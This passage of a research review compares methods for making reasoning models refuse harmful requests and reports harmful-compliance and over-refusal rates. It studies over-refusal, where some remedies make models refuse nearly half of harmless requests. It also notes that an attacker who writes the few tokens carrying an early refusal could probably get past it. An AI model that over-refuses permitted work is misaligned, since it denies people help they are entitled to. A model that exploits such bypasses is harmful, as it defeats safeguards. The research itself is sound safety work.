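The researchers chose this phrase by solving a small optimization problem. For a partly written thinking text $x'$, they wanted the phrase $s$ that changes the model's next-step probabilities least,

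$$\min_s \; \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x', s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

among those phrases that make a safe next step likely enough. GPT-4 proposed candidates of one to five tokens, and the researchers measured both quantities on 500 sample requests. Phrases such as "Wait, think again", which don't mention safety, left the score below the threshold. This is some evidence against the idea that "Wait" alone produced the gains from forced-long thinking in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, although the models and requests were different.

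Without any phrase, the safest of 20 candidates for the next step still scored below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough to reach it. The researchers interpret this to mean that safe continuations exist but the model almost never samples them without the phrase.

They then limited the reminders to the first $m$ steps of the thinking. Harmful compliance fell steeply as $m$ went from 0 to 3 and changed little after that. One model, R1-Onevision, complied with 69.1% of the requests in a set called Hades, compared with 19.1% for the Qwen model it came from. SafeThink reduced R1-Onevision's rate to 5.7%.

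The method has to run a second model alongside the first. The 500 sample requests also came from the same four collections as the test requests, which may make the result look better than it would on other requests. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, barely changed (65.2% to 65.0%), which is a good sign for ordinary use but provides little evidence about over-refusal.

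### Teaching the thinking itself

Another approach is to train on complete examples in which the thinking considers safety before the answer refuses or complies. STAR-1 uses only 1,000 of them. A larger model writes the thinking, guided by safety policies, and another model selects the best examples.

Training on a larger model's thinking can also make a model less safe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training on SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues built from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, raised Qwen3-8B's harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Chen and colleagues, using a different judge, measured a rise from 26.4% to 40.7%. Qwen3-8B's own refusals were evidently better than those it copied from DeepSeek-R1.

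ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' own method, therefore has the model write its own training examples. Before each harmful request, they add an instruction that calls the request harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model then writes thinking and a refusal. For harmless requests, it writes thinking and an answer without an added instruction. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removes unsafe outputs. They then fine-tune the model on what remains, with the instruction deleted, so it learns to produce the same thinking from the request alone.

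They give a mathematical reason for preferring the model's own text. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over outputs for some request, $\alpha$ the probability that an output passes the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of its own outputs that pass. For any set of training texts that all pass the filter, with distribution $r$,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \log \frac{1}{\alpha} + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

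The first term is the least the model must change to become safe on that request. If 10% of the model's outputs pass, it is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The second term is zero only when the training texts look exactly like the model's own safe outputs, and it is larger when they come from a teacher with a different style. *Retaining by Doing* makes a similar argument for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

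The instruction to refuse complicates the argument, because a model that reads "this is harmful" may write differently from one that works it out. Lee and colleagues bound this effect and show that ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than a teacher's text does if the effect is small enough. The data fit that picture. The original Qwen3-1.7B found its own safety texts very predictable, with a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.)

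One could also skip the instruction and keep only the safe outputs. Following SafeChain's procedure, Lee and colleagues drew five outputs for each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time has a $0.5^5$ chance of being kept, about 3%. The remaining requests were mainly ones Qwen3-8B already refused, so training on them taught it almost nothing.

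The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for two models. DirectRefusal is an older method that trains the model to refuse harmful requests after a short, fixed thinking text. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. The last column is the average score on four math and science tests.

| Model and method | StrongREJECT, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, over-refusal | Reasoning tests, correct |
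|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| with DirectRefusal | 1.9% | 28.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| with STAR-1 | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| with ThinkSafe | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| with DirectRefusal | 0.6% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| with STAR-1 | 3.5% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| with ThinkSafe | 26.5% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

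On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe looks close to ideal. On the distilled Llama, STAR-1 refuses many more harmful requests, but ThinkSafe has less effect on reasoning and on how the model handles harmless requests, leaving both almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues note that their method assumes the model can already refuse harmful requests, which may not be true without earlier safety training. That could be why the distilled Llama, which started from a base model, gained less.

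They also removed the thinking from the refusals and kept it in the answers to harmless requests. Their combined score, the average of three harmful rates and the over-refusal rate, got worse in the distilled Qwen (from 29.5% to 44.4%) and the distilled Llama (from 19.1% to 33.7%), but slightly better in Qwen3-0.6B. In the distilled models, writing out the reasons seems to help the refusal generalize, or perhaps a mix of replies with and without thinking is harder to learn from.

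Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to safety-tune its GPT-OSS models, also teaches a model to reason about safety in its thinking. It has the best record of any method in this group, since both models rank among the three safest in the survey by Li and colleagues. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-OSS-20B with the same model trained without deliberative alignment.

### Selecting examples by the size of the cliff

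*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses the end of the thinking to decide which examples to train on. Yin and colleagues run their refusal probe over each example and subtract the score at the closing tokens, $I'$, from the highest score during the thinking, $I$. They then fine-tune the model only on the examples where the difference

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

is largest. An example with a score of 0.9 in the thinking and 0.2 at the end has an MS of 0.7 and comes before one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

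They kept 700 of about 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples. The abstract gives this as 1.7% of the data and the introduction as 1.3%. The abstract's figure is right, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75% and the results table lists a 98.3% reduction.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
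| All (about 40,000) | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by a language model (5,616) | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest cliffs (700) | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

After training on the 700 examples, the rates of harmful responses ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, so the introduction's "below 5%" doesn't hold in every case. Training on the full set was still safer, but it lowered both models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about two points or more, compared with about one point or less for the smaller set.

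The baselines don't include 700 randomly drawn examples, the natural control. STAR-1 uses only 1,000, so perhaps any few hundred decent examples would have worked. Yin and colleagues also don't measure over-refusal. The selection makes sense even if the probe mainly detects harm during the thinking, because it then picks out requests that the model recognizes as harmful but answers anyway. But fine-tuning on those examples can change the model at every position, and the results don't show that the repair takes place at the closing tokens.

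### Tests on harder requests

Ri and colleagues tested nine remedies on the difficult harmful and harmless requests they had used to compare thinking on and off. The table shows three of the remedies on three models. Each cell gives the harmful compliance rate, the over-refusal rate and the gap $J$ between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
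|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% / 0.07 | 47.3% / 38.5% / 0.14 | 26.5% / 44.9% / 0.29 |
| SafePath, inserted | 68.2% / 13.5% / 0.18 | 31.9% / 71.9% / −0.04 | 22.5% / 48.8% / 0.29 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% / 0.14 | 35.8% / 45.3% / 0.19 | 71.7% / 14.8% / 0.14 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% / 0.25 | 40.8% / 40.8% / 0.18 | 18.8% / 52.3% / 0.29 |

ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B refuse most of the harmful requests, but also nearly half of the harmless ones. With the SafePath primer, Phi refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly trade answering harmful requests for refusing harmless ones, rather than reducing both errors.

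The rise in $J$ for Qwen3-8B, from 0.07 to 0.25, is compatible with them. $J$ is always small for a model that refuses almost nothing, so it can grow simply because the model refuses more. A rough calculation separates this effect from any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It assumes that the model gives each request a danger score and refuses above some cutoff, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of the same width. Based on the original error rates, the centers are 0.43 standard deviations apart. If ThinkSafe had only lowered the cutoff until the model refused 44.6% of the harmless requests, harmful compliance would have fallen to about 38%. It fell to 30.9%, so nearly nine tenths of the drop could come from a general readiness to refuse, and the rest from telling the requests apart better.

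Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 had a worse result than a trade-off. Harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, whereas the same calculation gives about 61% for a higher cutoff alone. SafeKey, which trains on the same data with an extra loss, had nearly the same effect. A thousand examples of another model's safety thinking apparently undid part of OpenAI's training, so thinking-based refusals can be as easy to disturb as those learned at the first token.

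Ri and colleagues also tested whether the remedies make the thinking more decisive, again counting changes of stance and those that significantly affected the answer. Inserting reminders reduced both counts in almost every case. With the SafePath primer, the number of significant changes per thinking text fell from 0.19 to 0.03 for Olmo and from 0.14 to 0.05 for Phi. The primer seems to fix the model's stance at the start, and the model then writes thinking that matches it.

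Training had mixed effects. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own text, left the outcome as predictable from the first thinking token as before and reduced both kinds of stance change. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use text from other models, made the outcome less predictable at that token, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, and mostly preserved the significant changes. These two methods may leave more of the decision to the thinking, or they may blur a signal the model had been using. Their error rates give no evidence that the lower predictability led to better decisions.

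But counting changes of stance can miss thinking that matters. A model that reasons through a policy to a refusal without ever leaning towards compliance has a count of zero, even if every sentence of its reasoning contributed to the refusal. So the test is good evidence that the remedies don't make models reconsider more often, but weaker evidence that the thinking they teach has no effect.

### Why the scores for one method differ so much

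Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate from 0.4% to 1.2%, while Ri and colleagues report a rise from 6.0% to 44.6%. The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different harmless requests. Lee and colleagues used XSTest, a set of short questions that current models handle easily, while Ri and colleagues chose harder sets. The classifiers used to detect refusals matter less, because WildGuard, which Lee and colleagues used on XSTest, is also one of the four that Ri and colleagues used.

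For harmful requests, the judges differ in a more basic way. Llama-Guard-3 classifies replies as safe or harmful, while the classifiers that Ri and colleagues used label every reply as either a refusal or compliance. A reply that steers the user toward something harmless therefore passes with Llama-Guard-3 but counts as compliance with the classifiers. The choice of judge makes a large difference even on identical requests. Before any remedy, Qwen3-8B had a StrongREJECT rate of 4.5% in Lee and colleagues' tests and 26.4% in Chen and colleagues' tests, where DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether replies failed to refuse.

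Llama-Guard-3 graded the trained model and had also filtered ThinkSafe's training examples. Some of ThinkSafe's lead over other methods may therefore come from training on text that the same classifier had approved.

Harder requests can't explain every disagreement. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested SafePath and STAR-1 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and measured over-refusal on XSTest, the easy set:

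| Version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| SafePath | 41.2% | 0.0% |
| STAR-1 | 36.4% | 2.4% |

The two groups got nearly the same results for the original model, so neither the questions nor the judge can explain the differences in the other rows. The safety-trained models must have been different. Lee and colleagues say they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, in all their configurations. In their tests, SafePath hardly changed the model's response to harmful requests either. Fu and colleagues' versions refused far more requests of every kind and never complied with a harmful request stated plainly. A plausible explanation is that their versions were trained much more heavily.

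If so, SafePath and STAR-1 show low over-refusal in Lee and colleagues' tables partly because their training had little effect. ThinkSafe, however, greatly reduced harmful replies with the same light training. Its over-refusal on the harder set is still high enough that a developer would want to see both the harmful-reply and over-refusal rates.

### An early refusal or a reasoned one

PreSafe and the primers are meant to make the model decide whether to refuse before it has thought much. This helps in practice because the model uses very few tokens on requests it refuses, and the activations at the first thinking token already predict the outcome fairly well, so there is a signal to strengthen. But the refusal then depends on a few tokens in one place, as it did in chat models. Anyone who can write those tokens can probably get past it, unless the model also learns to refuse after it has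 started to comply. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples taught chat models to do that, and similar examples with a harmful start inside the thinking block would be an obvious addition to PreSafe.

An early refusal also can't use anything the model only works out later. Fu and colleagues studied requests whose harmful purpose the model has to infer from several parts of a text. Fifteen models almost always behaved safely when the same request appeared openly in a short prompt. When they had to infer the purpose, the average share of safe replies fell to 55%, and to 42% in the longest texts.

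More thinking helped considerably here. As GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort setting was raised, its share of safe replies rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Fu and colleagues read the thinking texts of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and found that it failed to recognize the inferred purpose as harmful in 72.7% of all outputs at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The effort setting may change other things besides the amount of thinking, but this is the clearest case so far in which thinking improves refusals. It also fits the finding that thinking seldom changes the outcome in ordinary safety tests, because the harm in those tests is usually visible in the request.

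One result from the same paper doesn't fit this division as well. On the inferred requests, the original R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was safe 34.2% of the time. STAR-1, which teaches safety reasoning, raised this to 55.0%, but SafePath's primer raised it to 82.3%. The SafePath version also refuses 41.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, so it may refuse when in doubt. Or a short reminder may affect whatever the model goes on to infer, while STAR-1's thousand worked examples may teach it to look for harm only where the examples had it.

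Reasoned refusals also seem to work differently inside the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse using three methods: plain example refusals, examples with reasoning that justifies the decision, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation, so it probably does more than move the old refusal to a later position. The model's architecture also affected the internal structure of the refusal and how reliably the researchers could steer it from outside.

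A distinct computation for refusal isn't necessarily more robust. Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and behavior that developers can correct with small edits. None of the three training methods produced all three. The first property matters most for displacement, because a refusal that relies on a few components is easier to suppress. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites work by Huang et al. that traces safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads.

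The harder problem is training reasoned refusals. A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish thinking that led to a refusal from thinking that merely came before one, and imitation can teach a model to write deliberation that doesn't affect its answer. Ri and colleagues suggest rewarding thinking that changes the outcome. Their resampling method could measure whether it does, but they haven't tried training with such a reward.

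A compromise would be to refuse at once when the harm is obvious and think longer when it isn't. RAPO, another method Ri and colleagues tested, comes close by training the model to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. It did better than ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B, with 34.7% harmful compliance, 35.0% over-refusal and a $J$ of 0.30. On GPT-OSS-20B it made both errors more common, with 44.0% harmful compliance and 67.5% over-refusal.

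That comparison didn't include PreSafe, the most direct attempt at an early refusal, so there are no results for it on the hard harmless requests. Testing it on them would show how much it over-refuses. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence prefilled at the start of the thinking would show whether it still refuses when the refusal's position shifts slightly.
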